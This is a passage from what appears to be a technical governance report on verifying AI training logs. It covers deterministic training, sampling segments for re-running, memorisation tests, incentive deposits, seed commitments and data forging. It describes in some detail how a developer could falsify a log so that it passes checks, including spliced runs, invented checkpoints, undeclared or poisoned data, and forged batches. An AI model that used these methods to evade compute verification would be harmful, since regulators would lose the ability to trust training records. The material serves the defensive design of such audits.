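The Prover can avoid the noise by training with bit-exact determinism, which means that repeating a computation gives the same result down to the last bit. The tolerance can then be zero, so a segment with a single wrong bit fails. The Verifier also no longer needs the Prover's copy of the final weights to measure a distance, because it can hash its own result and compare that with the committed hash.

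To produce identical results on every run, programs have to add numbers in a fixed order, even when a different order would be faster. This causes the largest slowdown in attention, the part of a language model that relates each word in a text to the others. When the chip calculates gradients for attention, many processors add to the same totals. In the deterministic version they must do so in a fixed order, so some sit idle until earlier additions finish. Qiang and colleagues found that this slowed the gradient calculation in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, by up to 37.9 percent. Most other operations already add in a fixed order or can do so with little slowdown.

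Qiang and colleagues recovered part of the lost speed by rearranging the work so that processors are less often ready to add to the same total at the same moment. This made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. A complete block of the network ran about 5 percent faster on average, which they say matches their experience of training on thousands of chips. These gains are relative to the older deterministic program, so they don't show that determinism no longer slows training. In one test with the longest sequences, the new schedule was slightly slower than the old one because the processors spent too long signalling to each other.

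The overhead for a whole run is lower than the attention figures, since attention is only part of the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured complete training steps for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Sequence length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes together.

| Sequence length | Normal step | Deterministic step | Added time |
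|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

The overhead of determinism rises with sequence length because attention takes up more of the step. Matrix multiplications added only about 0.8 percent, and communication between the chips added almost nothing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that determinism would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a training run that costs $100 million. This is the largest item in their overhead budget, and the upper estimate uses most of the single-digit percentage they allow.

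This test used eight chips, while the largest Llama run used 16,384. Each chip in the test stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest when it needed them. Very large runs usually also split the calculations within each layer among chips, a method called tensor parallelism, and the chips must add up their partial results after every split. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the standard method for adding up these results inside a server stopped being repeatable when the data exceeded 128 megabytes. The two repeatable alternatives reduced communication speed by 64 and 89 percent.

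Their estimates of the effect on a whole run differ. In one place they write that the better alternative could add 6 to 10 percent to the time of each step, but in another they expect the effect to be small because chips can communicate and calculate at the same time. They propose a special program for the addition that would take advantage of the chips and message sizes staying fixed during a run, but they haven't tested the complete arrangement. So the overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent was measured only for a modest model on one server, and the overhead for frontier models remains an estimate.

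Developers have reasons of their own to accept some of the overhead of deterministic training. A repeatable run makes it easier to find out why training went wrong or whether a change to the model helped, and Qiang and colleagues write that industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training as standard practice. If a developer already trains this way, verification adds no further overhead for determinism. Otherwise, determinism adds overhead to every step of the original run, even if the Verifier later repeats only a few. A developer can't make a run deterministic afterward, because an ordinary run doesn't record the order in which numbers were added.

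Whole-number arithmetic would avoid the problem, because the order in which whole numbers are added doesn't affect the total, as long as it fits in the available space. Current chips can multiply 8-bit integers and add up the products in 32 bits, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model that has used this for all its pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a general collection of data.

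### Getting the same answer on different chips

Fixing the order of additions works for one type of chip, but a regulator may own another type. Srivastava and colleagues developed a method for that case. Both sides calculate in higher precision than the model needs, for instance with 64-bit numbers for a 32-bit model, and round after each intermediate operation. This removes most hardware noise, which is in the last few digits.

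Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between two roundings. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, which turns a difference of 0.0002 into a difference of 1. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies the choice. Simple rounding is safer for values far from a boundary, so the method includes a threshold for which choices to record.

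With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The trainer has to store many rounding choices, although the threshold reduces the number. Much of the arithmetic in large language models also uses 16-bit numbers because they are faster, so higher precision would lose some of the speed that makes large runs affordable. The auditor is also copying choices made by the party it is checking, so it should at least confirm that each recorded choice concerns a value that really was near a boundary.

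Srivastava and colleagues use identical results to settle disputes in front of a judge with little computing power. The auditor repeats the complete training run, and both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the two runs agree. If they don't, the sides compare hashes further down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about twenty comparisons. The judge re-runs only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who was wrong. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

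Ordinary hardware noise makes the procedure useless, because two honest parties would get different hashes from the first checkpoint onwards. Even without noise, it is an expensive way to inspect a frontier model, since the auditor has to pay for a second training run. The last step is the most useful to a regulator. If a developer disputes a failed check of a single segment, a third party can narrow the disagreement down to a few training steps and repeat those.

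### What exact repetition leaves open

Determinism makes the choice of hardware more important. A Verifier that allows a tolerance can use any machine whose results come close enough, but one that requires an exact match needs the same type of chip, the same library versions and the same division of work between chips, or a method like that of Srivastava and colleagues. The training log has to record all of this. The specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose includes the number format, the rounding rule, the type of chip, the version of the attention program and the exact order in which chips add up their results.

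A Verifier may not be able to buy the hardware, because some developers train on chips that they design themselves and don't sell. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover could repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The Verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments between checkpoints and ask the Prover to do the same with it, until the remaining segment was small enough for the Verifier to check. For example, a segment of 1,000 steps could be narrowed to 100, then to 10. But even a single training step of the largest Llama model needs enough memory for 810 gigabytes of weights, plus the running averages and intermediate results, so the Verifier would still need a group of suitable chips or a cryptographic proof that the Prover ran the last segment correctly. It would also need a sound way of choosing the segments.

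If training is deterministic, the Verifier can repeat a segment and check for an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance for hardware noise. If the hashes match, training on the logged data with the logged settings produces the logged checkpoint, and the developer can't have hidden an unlogged change to the weights in that segment by passing it off as noise. But if a developer could find a false history made up entirely of genuine training steps, every segment of it would also match exactly.

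## Checking a small part of a long log

Re-running a whole training log takes as much computation as the training did. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. So even a Verifier that could reproduce any segment exactly would re-run only a few, and would need a reason to believe the rest.

### What random sampling can find

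Suppose a log has N segments, m of them false, and the Verifier re-runs k segments chosen at random. The probability that it misses every false one is

P(miss) = C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ (1 − m/N)ᵏ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation works when k is a small part of N.

If 100 of the 10,000 segments in a log are false, a randomly chosen segment has a 99 percent chance of being true. The chance that 300 checks find only true segments is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. With 3 percent of the compute used for training, the Verifier therefore has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. That chance is much lower if only a few segments are false.

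| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 3 | 9% | about 6,300 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

With three false segments, the Verifier has to re-run about 63 percent of the log to reach 95 percent, which is hardly a saving.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the log. If 1 percent are false, about 300 checks are enough for 10,000 segments or for 10 million. A Verifier can therefore repeat less of the training by asking for shorter segments. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3 percent of the training. But shorter segments require the Prover to store more copies of the model's weights, and 10,000 copies for the largest Llama model already take up 8.1 petabytes. Shorter segments also don't help against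 a falsehood confined to a few steps, because those steps remain a tiny share of the log however finely the Verifier divides it.

A falsehood spread through the whole run is much easier to find. If a developer added undeclared data to every segment, checking one segment could be enough to find it. In tests with alterations distributed uniformly over the run, Liu and Sharma replayed 1 percent of training steps and detected the altered data with near certainty at every level that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Replaying 1 percent of steps has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps, but only a 1 percent chance of catching a single false step.

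The number of false segments in a log is also a poor measure of how much training the log leaves out. If a log joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, only the segment at the join is false, but all the early training of the second run is missing. For a claim about total compute, that one segment could matter more than a hundred other false segments.

The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the Verifier re-runs it. If the tolerance for hardware noise lets half of the false segments through, 300 checks on a log with 1 percent false segments catch at least one 78 percent of the time instead of 95. The formula also assumes that the Prover can't predict the draw. In *OVIG*, the draw depends partly on a public random value that becomes available only after the Prover has committed to its checkpoints. The segments also have to form a single chain, in which each segment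 starts from the weights the previous one produced and the final segment produces the model under inspection. Otherwise the Verifier could find that every segment it draws is genuine without learning anything about that model.

### Is there a better way to choose?

A Verifier could do better than chance if some segments were informative about the others. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined this idea in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, an earlier version of their paper on noise and tolerances. A representative subset of a log is a set of its updates that contains at least one invalid update whenever the log does, so checking the subset is as good as checking the whole log.

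The stated assumption is that a representative subset smaller than the whole log exists. The definition of a representative subset, taken literally, makes this easy to satisfy. If a log contains a false update, that update alone is a representative subset, and if it contains none, any subset will do. It is hard to find such a subset without first checking the whole log.

Checking a small part of the log by re-running it is hard because each check starts from a logged checkpoint. If segment 5,000 is false but the Prover trained honestly from its endpoint, segment 5,001 will still reproduce perfectly. The only false segment could be anywhere, so a rule that selects fixed positions has to select all of them. A better rule would have to use the log's contents, particularly how its updates depend on each other. Fang and colleagues say it would look for updates that were necessary for reaching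 the final model, or that could not exist if earlier ones had been wrong. Nobody knows how to identify such updates, although researchers who study training methods have worked on related questions for years.

Jia and colleagues had proposed a simpler rule for Proof-of-Learning: check the largest updates in each pass through the data. They reasoned that a falsified log would probably contain unusually large jumps. But the Verifier considers each update separately under this rule, and a Prover that knows the rule can influence which updates are checked. Fang and colleagues showed that a log could pass because its largest updates were valid, even though some unchecked updates were invalid. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Random selection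 avoids the problem but can miss rare falsehoods.

### A test cheap enough for every segment

Choi and colleagues took another approach and looked for a test so cheap that the Verifier wouldn't have to choose. They used the fact that a model fits data it has just trained on slightly better than comparable data it has never seen. For a piece of training data d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

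M(d, W) = average of L(d′, W) over held-out data d′ − L(d, W)

where L is the loss. The held-out data come from the same source, but the Prover sets them aside and does not train on them. To see what happened during segment i, the Verifier computes the change in memorisation between the two checkpoints around it:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loss on held-out text falls from 3.30 to 3.25 during a segment, while the loss on the segment's own text falls from 3.30 to 3.20. The model got better at language in general, which lowered both losses by 0.05, and training on the segment's text lowered the loss on that text by another 0.05. Subtracting the held-out loss removes the effect of general progress, and comparing two checkpoints removes the effect of some texts being easier than others.

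The Verifier can use these values to test whether the logged data belong to the segment. It finds the median Δ for data from the whole run and counts how many texts from the claimed segment lie above it. If the claimed data had no special connection to the segment, each text would have a 50 percent chance of lying above the median. With 100 texts, 65 or more would then lie above it only about 0.2 percent of the time.

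The Verifier uses a second test to estimate how much of the claimed data the Prover skipped. It finds the value of Δ below which a tenth of the held-out texts fall, then counts how many of the claimed training texts also fall below it. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall below that value too. If 3 percent of the claimed texts do, then at most about 3/10, or 30 percent, of the segment's data can have been skipped. This is only an upper limit, because some texts that the model did train on may also score low. A high estimate is a reason to re-run the segment, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

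Both tests work on a small sample of the data. With 1 percent of the texts, the Verifier calculates four sets of losses, two on the claimed data (one for each of two checkpoints), one on held-out data, and one on data from the rest of the run. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training update, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training. This covers every segment with less than half the computation needed to re-run 300 segments out of 10,000.

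### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on the GPT-2 model from their re-running tests, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the dataset. On average, the model showed the strongest memorisation of each segment's data at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and the effect faded over later checkpoints. The same pattern appeared when the model went through the data twice. It disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a different order of the data, so it depended on when the model saw each text.

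They also tested three models from the Pythia series, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, which trained them, had published their checkpoints and the exact order of their data. The effect was clearer in the larger models, sometimes even with a sample of 0.1 percent. Near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, the effect became hard to see in the smallest model but was still clear in the last few checkpoints of the largest. This is encouraging for frontier models, though the largest Llama model has about 400 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model in the test.

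The researchers then created false logs and checked whether the tests would flag them:

- **Missing data.** They left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's declared data. The estimate for GPT-2 consistently separated even the smallest omission from honest training, over 20 repetitions. It also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but was too loose for the smallest.
- **Two runs joined together.** The weights jumped by an unusual amount at the join. The later checkpoints also showed no memory of the data that the log listed before it.
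- **Invented checkpoints.** The loss on held-out data looked smooth, so a Verifier watching only that curve would have seen nothing odd. The memorisation pattern was missing from the invented checkpoints, even in a sample of 1 percent.

The tests can't detect undeclared extra data. The Verifier can calculate memorisation only for texts it has, and a developer hiding data doesn't hand it over. The declared texts still leave their usual traces, so a segment with additional training looks the same as an accurately declared one. This is a serious limitation for compute thresholds, because a developer trying to stay below a threshold has a reason to declare less training than it did, while the tests are good at showing that it did less than it declared.

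Choi and colleagues therefore combine the tests with other checks. The Verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and looks for sudden changes in the loss on held-out data. It re-runs every segment that looks suspicious and a few chosen at random. In the GPT-2 experiments, undeclared data in one segment made that segment's weight change stand out from those of its neighbours. If a developer adds data to every segment, the whole curve shifts and no segment stands out, but re-running almost any random segment should then reveal the additions.

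Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would not catch a modest amount of additional data in a few segments, because the weight changes would look normal and a random sample would probably miss the affected segments. They also warn that combinations of falsehoods might defeat tests that catch each one separately. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training, so there is no fixed dataset to test against.

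### Later evidence on memorisation

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) have since found, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, that language models memorise more of the data they saw later in training and retain detectable information about the order in which they saw it. They wanted to determine whether a model or a text derives from a particular original model. Their findings are evidence for the effect behind the tests, but they don't show how well a Verifier could find a false segment in a log.

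Two papers from 2026 compared the tests with newer methods. Liu and Sharma confirmed what Choi and colleagues had said, that the tests couldn't reliably detect added data. The *OVIG* experiments used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and a simulated trainer that tried to change the model's answers on 100 selected examples. 86 percent of the changes succeeded, both with no verification and when the trainer had to pass a memorisation test.

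This is less damaging than it looks, because *OVIG* applied the test to segments of only ten steps, without the re-running that accompanies it in the full protocol, and against a kind of targeted change that Choi and colleagues had already said they couldn't detect. Still, a Verifier shouldn't treat a normal memorisation pattern as evidence that nobody tampered with the model's behaviour. Nobody appears to have tried the full protocol on a frontier-size model.

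### Statistical screening

*SciCheck* also combines a test of the whole run that takes little compute with re-running a few segments. At every training step, the trainer records statistics such as the loss, the size of the gradient and how consistently the gradient's entries point in the same direction. The Verifier compares these with statistics from the reference run it uses to set its tolerance, and flags runs that differ. It then re-runs ten randomly drawn segments of 50 steps each.

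The main experiment used 1,620 runs of three kinds of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some runs were honest. In others, the researchers reversed part of the gradient, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped part of the training and filled the gap in the record. The complete system rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. It also rejected 4.4 percent of the honest runs of one network, an image classifier, and no honest runs of the other two.

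Nearly all of this accuracy came from re-running. The statistical screen could detect strong changes to the gradient, but it was almost useless against fabricated records. Given one fabricated and one honest run, no detector rated the fabricated one as more suspicious in over 56 percent of cases, and guessing would give 50 percent. The trainer supplies the statistics, so they look normal if they describe real training from elsewhere in the run or from another run.

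For the re-running part, the paper gives the same sampling formula. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the Verifier draws k, it catches the run with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The measured results for ten draws are close to this:

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted chance of passing, at most | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
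| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure comes from the image classifier, for which 22 of 45 runs with 10 percent fabrication passed. In 21 of them, the ten draws missed the fabricated part. In the other, the Verifier drew a segment containing false steps, but the trainer had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps correctly. The error was 0.58, below that Verifier's unusually loose tolerance of 0.65. To catch 95 percent of runs with 10 percent fabrication, the Verifier would need 29 draws instead of ten.

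The design also reveals the drawn segments one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, so that the trainer can delete the other checkpoints and save storage. A trainer that has seen all ten draws then knows nobody will check the rest of the run. The paper suggests deciding separately whether to check each segment, with a fixed probability, so that past draws give no information about future ones. The experiments did not include trainers that adapt their records to the checks, and the largest network tested was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-2. So the experiments support the sampling formula, but they don't give a Verifier a reliable way to screen the segments it doesn't draw.

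### Making cheating unprofitable

If a Verifier can't catch every false segment, it may still be able to make false segments unprofitable. Zhao and colleagues call a scheme incentive-secure if honest training always earns the trainer a higher expected profit than cheating. They designed their scheme for a blockchain, where strangers earn money by training models for others and may be tempted to skip part of the work.

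In the simplest case, a trainer receives a payment R for a job that costs M, and the Verifier checks one randomly chosen stage. A trainer that does only a share ρ of the work pays ρM and passes with probability ρ, so its expected profit is

ρR − ρM = ρ(R − M)

If the payment is $200 and the work costs $100, an honest trainer earns $100, while one that does half the work earns $50 on average. A single check therefore makes honesty the most profitable choice, even though it misses half of the trainers that do half the work. Skipping a little work saves little money, and skipping a lot will probably lose the trainer its payment.

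More checks are necessary when trainers compete to finish first, since skipping work then also improves the chance of winning. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the competition, the number of checks needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of stages. If a caught trainer also pays a fine comparable to the payment, a fixed number of checks is enough. They tested the scheme on two small image-recognition tasks with 1,000 stages each. When each of five verifiers checked at least ten stages, a trainer lost money unless it did at least 90 percent of the work honestly.

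The verifiers need incentives too. If the scheme works, nobody cheats, and a verifier can collect its fee by approving everything without looking. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the trainer process some stages with a different, approved random seed. Verifiers earn a reward for each of these harmless "flags" they find, so they have a reason to check even when all trainers are honest. The analysis assumes that trainers and verifiers don't collude. *SEDULity* (2025), another blockchain scheme, also divides the work among a committee. Each member draws its own random stages, and if one finds a false stage, the others re-run it to confirm.

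*OVIG* requires trainers to pay a deposit, which they lose if a check fails. The condition for a sufficient penalty L is

L > [(C_honest − C_cheat) + (1 − p)V] / (p − η) − R

Here C_honest and C_cheat are the costs of honest and dishonest training, p is the probability of detection, η is the probability that an honest trainer fails by mistake, R is the payment, and V is any private benefit from cheating successfully. The paper's calculated deposit for a small fine-tuning job is $2,436 if the committee checks 1 percent of the run, $493 if it checks 5 percent, and $181 if it checks 15 percent.

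### Could a fine deter a state?

The private benefit V is small when a contractor wants to save on electricity, but it dominates the formula when a developer wants to hide a forbidden training run. If successful cheating is worth $10 billion, then, ignoring the smaller terms, the penalty has to exceed about $530 million when the chance of detection is 95 percent. When the chance is 9 percent, as in the example of three false segments, the penalty has to exceed about $100 billion.

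Even for companies, existing fines may be too small for such low detection rates. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion. If the chance of detection is 9 percent, that fine would outweigh gains only up to about $300 million.

Where no court can collect a fine from a state, two governments could deposit money with a third party in advance. They would need to agree on the amount, but neither can reliably estimate how much the other would value a secret lead in AI. *OVIG* assumes that participants maximise their expected monetary payoff, which may not be true of a government that believes its security is at stake.

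Incentive-secure schemes have a more basic problem when used to enforce compute limits. They can tolerate a low chance of catching small cheats because a contractor that skips one stage saves only that stage's computation. But a state evading a compute limit wants to hide computation rather than save it, and its benefit doesn't grow with the number of false segments. A single false segment can conceal an entire earlier run, so the smallest falsification, which is the hardest to detect, may also be the most useful to the state.

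The more realistic penalty between states is the other side's reaction, such as sanctions or leaving the agreement. The threat of leaving deters a state that values the agreement, but a state that would rather race loses little if the agreement collapses after it has gained a head start. Repeated inspections help somewhat, because a committed log remains available and the Verifier can draw new segments each time. Ten inspections, each covering 300 new segments, would have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of three false segments, but they would also require rerunning 30 percent of the training. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it falls to 30 percent.

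## Whether a different history could lead to the same weights

A training log can be false even if re-running it gives exactly the recorded weights, because more than one sequence of genuine training steps may end in the same weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the distance between w and 3. After 50 steps, a run that started at 0 and a run that started at 10 are both within about 0.0001 of 3. Anyone who re-runs either history will find no errors, and can't tell from the final weight which one happened.

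The uniqueness premise is that different training histories don't lead to the same weights in the large neural networks a regulator cares about. Choi and colleagues require that the Prover, even with a large amount of time to search, be unable to find a second dataset and suitable settings that would produce the same final weights through honest training. For a compute threshold, the dangerous case is a second history much shorter than the real one.

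### An open question about training

Fang and colleagues studied a weaker condition, which they call cheapness. Let F be any method that receives a dataset D and final weights W, and produces a valid log that leads from one to the other. Let C be the cost of producing a log. The condition is

E[C(F(D, W))] ≥ E[C(P)]

where P is a log from honest training that ends in W, and E stands for the average. In other words, knowing the destination doesn't make it cheaper to find a valid path there.

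Nobody has proved this for neural networks. Their loss has many low points, and training can end in any of them. The open question is whether knowing one of these points helps someone find other valid paths to it. Fang and colleagues point out that an answer would matter beyond training logs, for instance to research on transferring knowledge between models.

Random sampling is provably an inefficient way to find a history that took much less computation than average. Suppose somebody repeatedly samples honest training histories that end in the weights W, hoping for one that took at most a fraction c of the average computation. If the computation has mean E and variance V, the share of such histories is at most P = V/((1 − c)²E²). A two-thirds chance of finding one takes at least log(1/3)/log(1 − P) attempts. For example, if the standard deviation is 5 percent of the mean, a two-thirds chance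 of finding a history that took half the average computation requires at least about 110 attempts. This bound doesn't apply to a method designed to find such histories.

Even a proof that faking a training history costs at least as much as training the model would not be enough for a regulator, because a developer hiding a forbidden run may be willing to pay that much.

### Chance and deliberate search

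Separate training runs end far apart, which is the best evidence that different histories lead to different weights. In the repeated runs of a small image classifier described in the section on hardware noise, the final weights were farther from each other than from zero. Fang and colleagues found the same with a larger classifier, ResNet-50, whose final weights were 58.1 apart on average and 44.6 from zero. These gaps are far larger than hardware noise and hardly varied from pair to pair, so an ordinary training run is very unlikely to reach another run's weights by chance.

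However, none of those runs was designed to reach another run's weights. Independent runs will almost never end at the same weights, but someone who already has the final weights might still be able to construct a different training run that reaches them.

Fang and colleagues therefore also used the known final weights to search deliberately for a different history that would produce them. They varied the order of the data, the data themselves and the training rule, but no search produced a valid history. In one test, no single training example moved the model closer to those weights. In another, the distance kept falling but was still far from zero after 200 passes through the data, as many as in the original training. They believe no method works yet, but acknowledge that other searches might work and expect that advances in learning theory could produce a successful method.

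These results are more reassuring for a court than for a regulator. The searches were limited to about as much compute as honest training, and they did not use the original starting weights, data order or intermediate checkpoints. A developer has all of these and can use more compute. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights, one step at a time, takes at least as much compute as training, but their argument has the same limitation.

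Uniqueness applies to a model's weights, not its behaviour. Fang and colleagues note that making a model that behaves like another is easier than finding a second path to the same weights. For example, a developer could train a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model's log could be entirely accurate yet omit the computation used to train the existing one. The Verifier therefore has to check that the model in use has exactly the logged weights, and account separately for any model that supplied training data.

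### A test for ownership disputes

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does not require the Verifier to see the training data. The test is intended for a court or patent office that receives several training records for one model and has to identify the real trainer.

A theorem about forgeries in which the thief manipulates the training procedure rests on two assumptions. The first is that a thief can't reach the stolen weights with less computation than honest training unless the thief's training procedure has those weights built in. This comes close to assuming an answer to the open question. The second is that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than running an ordinary training step. If both assumptions hold, the checkpoints in an honest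 record depend more strongly on the training data than those in a forged one.

Measuring this dependence directly is impractical because the checkpoints contain too many numbers. The Verifier instead constructs a small artificial dataset that moves the model along roughly the recorded path. This technique, called trajectory matching, comes from research on compressing datasets. The Verifier then trains three new models on the artificial data and tests them on real images. If real data produced the recorded path, the artificial data should contain some of what the model learned from the real data.

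Chang and colleagues tried this on three networks and two collections of images, with seven forged records in each case. With their largest artificial datasets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest record always came first. Its accuracy was between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery, and the advantage was greatest for the largest network on the harder collection. Smaller datasets were less reliable. In one test with 10 images, the honest record scored 60 percent as high as the best forgery.

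The method appeals to regulators because it keeps the training data private. But it picks the best of several competing records, while a regulator usually has one log and no accurate one to compare it with. The regulator would need a pass mark that works for a single log, and evidence that the test also catches a developer willing to spend more than the original training cost.

### Deriving the starting weights and data order from the data

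Choi and colleagues leave the open question unanswered and try to remove the choices that a deliberate search would need. They don't let the Prover choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Both follow from the dataset:

1. The Prover fixes its dataset, D = {d₁, …, dₐ}, and hashes every data point.
2. It joins these hashes, adds a random 32-bit number, and hashes the result to get the seed.
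3. Two publicly known generators turn the seed into the starting weights and a random order for the data.
4. The Prover sets aside the last part of that order as held-out data for the memorisation tests, and trains on the rest.
5. The Verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the log has the right starting weights and data order. It needs only the hashes of the data for this.

The formula for the seed is

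s(D, s_rand) = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

where H is a public hash function, ∘ means joining two strings end to end, and s_rand is the random number. The Prover chooses s_rand so that it can run several experiments on the same data.

Suppose the Prover wants to claim that it trained on a slightly different dataset. Changing one letter of one document changes that document's hash, and therefore the seed, all the starting weights and the order of the data. The real checkpoints no longer fit the claim, because they start from different weights. The Prover would need a new sequence of checkpoints that ends at the old final weights, without being able to choose the starting weights or the order of the data. It also can't easily tailor the data to steer the run, because it would need to know the weights at the time each batch is used, and those weights depend on the data.

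The Verifier must also confirm that the run used the required order. The memorisation tests can help confirm this, but they show only which segment a text belongs to, not where it falls within the segment, so the Prover has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data. If the checkpoints fit the required order better than a random order, Choi and colleagues conclude that D is the only dataset anyone could efficiently find that would produce those checkpoints through honest training.

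*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* suggests another possible check, which tests whether a finished model's behaviour is statistically independent of the order of data in a particular run. The test relies on the trainer having shuffled the data at random, and a seed of this kind would give the Verifier evidence that they did. It is still unknown how useful the test would be for checking a developer's own log, and it would probably reveal less about the beginning of a run, because early data leaves weaker traces.

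### What the seed defence assumes

Choi and colleagues first assume that the hash function is a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives a truly random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. Then the only way to find two seeds that give similar starting weights or data orders is to guess and check. Even 100 data points have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, so guessing would be hopeless. They acknowledge that no real hash function is a random oracle, and leave it to others to find a more realistic assumption.

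Choi and colleagues also assume that nobody can craft data in advance that would push a model in a chosen direction whatever its current weights. Such data could steer a training run even if the Prover didn't know how the run would unfold. In 2023 they knew of no way to make such data, but they had no proof that it was impossible.

Finally, training from different random starts must usually end in different places, unlike in the one-weight model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that it does. The units in a hidden layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Swapping units in the starting weights swaps them in the final weights too. The usual random starts make all arrangements equally likely, so training is equally likely to end in any of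 them. If the arrangements are far enough apart, at most one can be close to the target, and the chance of reaching it is negligible.

The argument fails if the arrangements are close together. Choi and colleagues mention a network whose training labels are all zero and whose weights all shrink to zero, which makes every arrangement identical. They haven't worked out general conditions that would rule out such cases, but the Verifier can check a particular model by rearranging its units and measuring how far apart the resulting weights are.

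The argument also covers only random starts with a fixed sequence of data. The seed is meant to restrict the Prover to roughly that situation, and the distances Fang and colleagues measured are good evidence that random attempts fail there. But Choi and colleagues ran no experiments against the seed defence itself, because they considered their argument sufficient. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calls for further work to assess the claims made for their protocol, which they tested only on language models.

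### Committing before training starts

The seed formula includes the data but not the settings, so a Prover that keeps its dataset and s_rand but claims a different learning rate gets the same seed. If the Prover could choose the settings after seeing the final weights, it could attempt the kind of deliberate search that the seed is meant to prevent.

Shavit proposes that the Prover commit to its settings and training batches before the run starts. The chip's firmware stores the hash of this commitment, which proves that the Prover made it before the firmware took a snapshot of the weights. When the Prover commits, it doesn't know how the training will unfold or when the firmware will take the snapshot, so it can't design a false history that ends in the weights that the snapshot records.

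Fang and colleagues also recommend commitments, because proofs about training may have to wait for advances in theory. Committing to the data forces the Prover to prepare all of it before submitting the log, so it can't later invent data for only the steps the Verifier decides to check. Fang and colleagues also want a timestamp on the log or its signature, for instance in a public ledger. Jia and colleagues had favoured publishing the training data, but Fang and colleagues consider this unnecessary and a risk to privacy. The Prover can instead publish hashes and show the data to the Verifier over a secure channel.

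A commitment proves only that the Prover fixed its account before the snapshot. If the Prover had already trained the model on machines that took no snapshots, it would know the final weights when it made the commitment. The Verifier also needs to tie each run to a single commitment, because a Prover that made several could later present whichever one fits best.

Honest developers may find a strict commitment hard to keep, because they sometimes lower the learning rate or remove faulty data when a run goes badly. The Verifier could allow such changes if the developer commits to each one before the steps it affects. But the developer would know the current weights when making each change, so every change would restore some of the freedom that the original commitment removed.

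### Different data behind the same checkpoints

A false history could keep every real checkpoint and replace only the data, if other batches would have changed the weights in almost the same way. Researchers call this data forging. It could let a developer claim either that a model was trained on a certain document or that it wasn't, and support either claim with a log that passes the Verifier's checks.

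Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether the errors from known forging methods could pass as hardware noise. They trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights and recomputed each training step ten times. They compared the largest differences between the recomputed results with the errors from forged batches.

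| What the forgery replaced | Number format | Error compared with the largest hardware noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | Standard 32-bit or 16-bit | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Whole batch | bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | About 100 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | Similar, or about 10 times as large |

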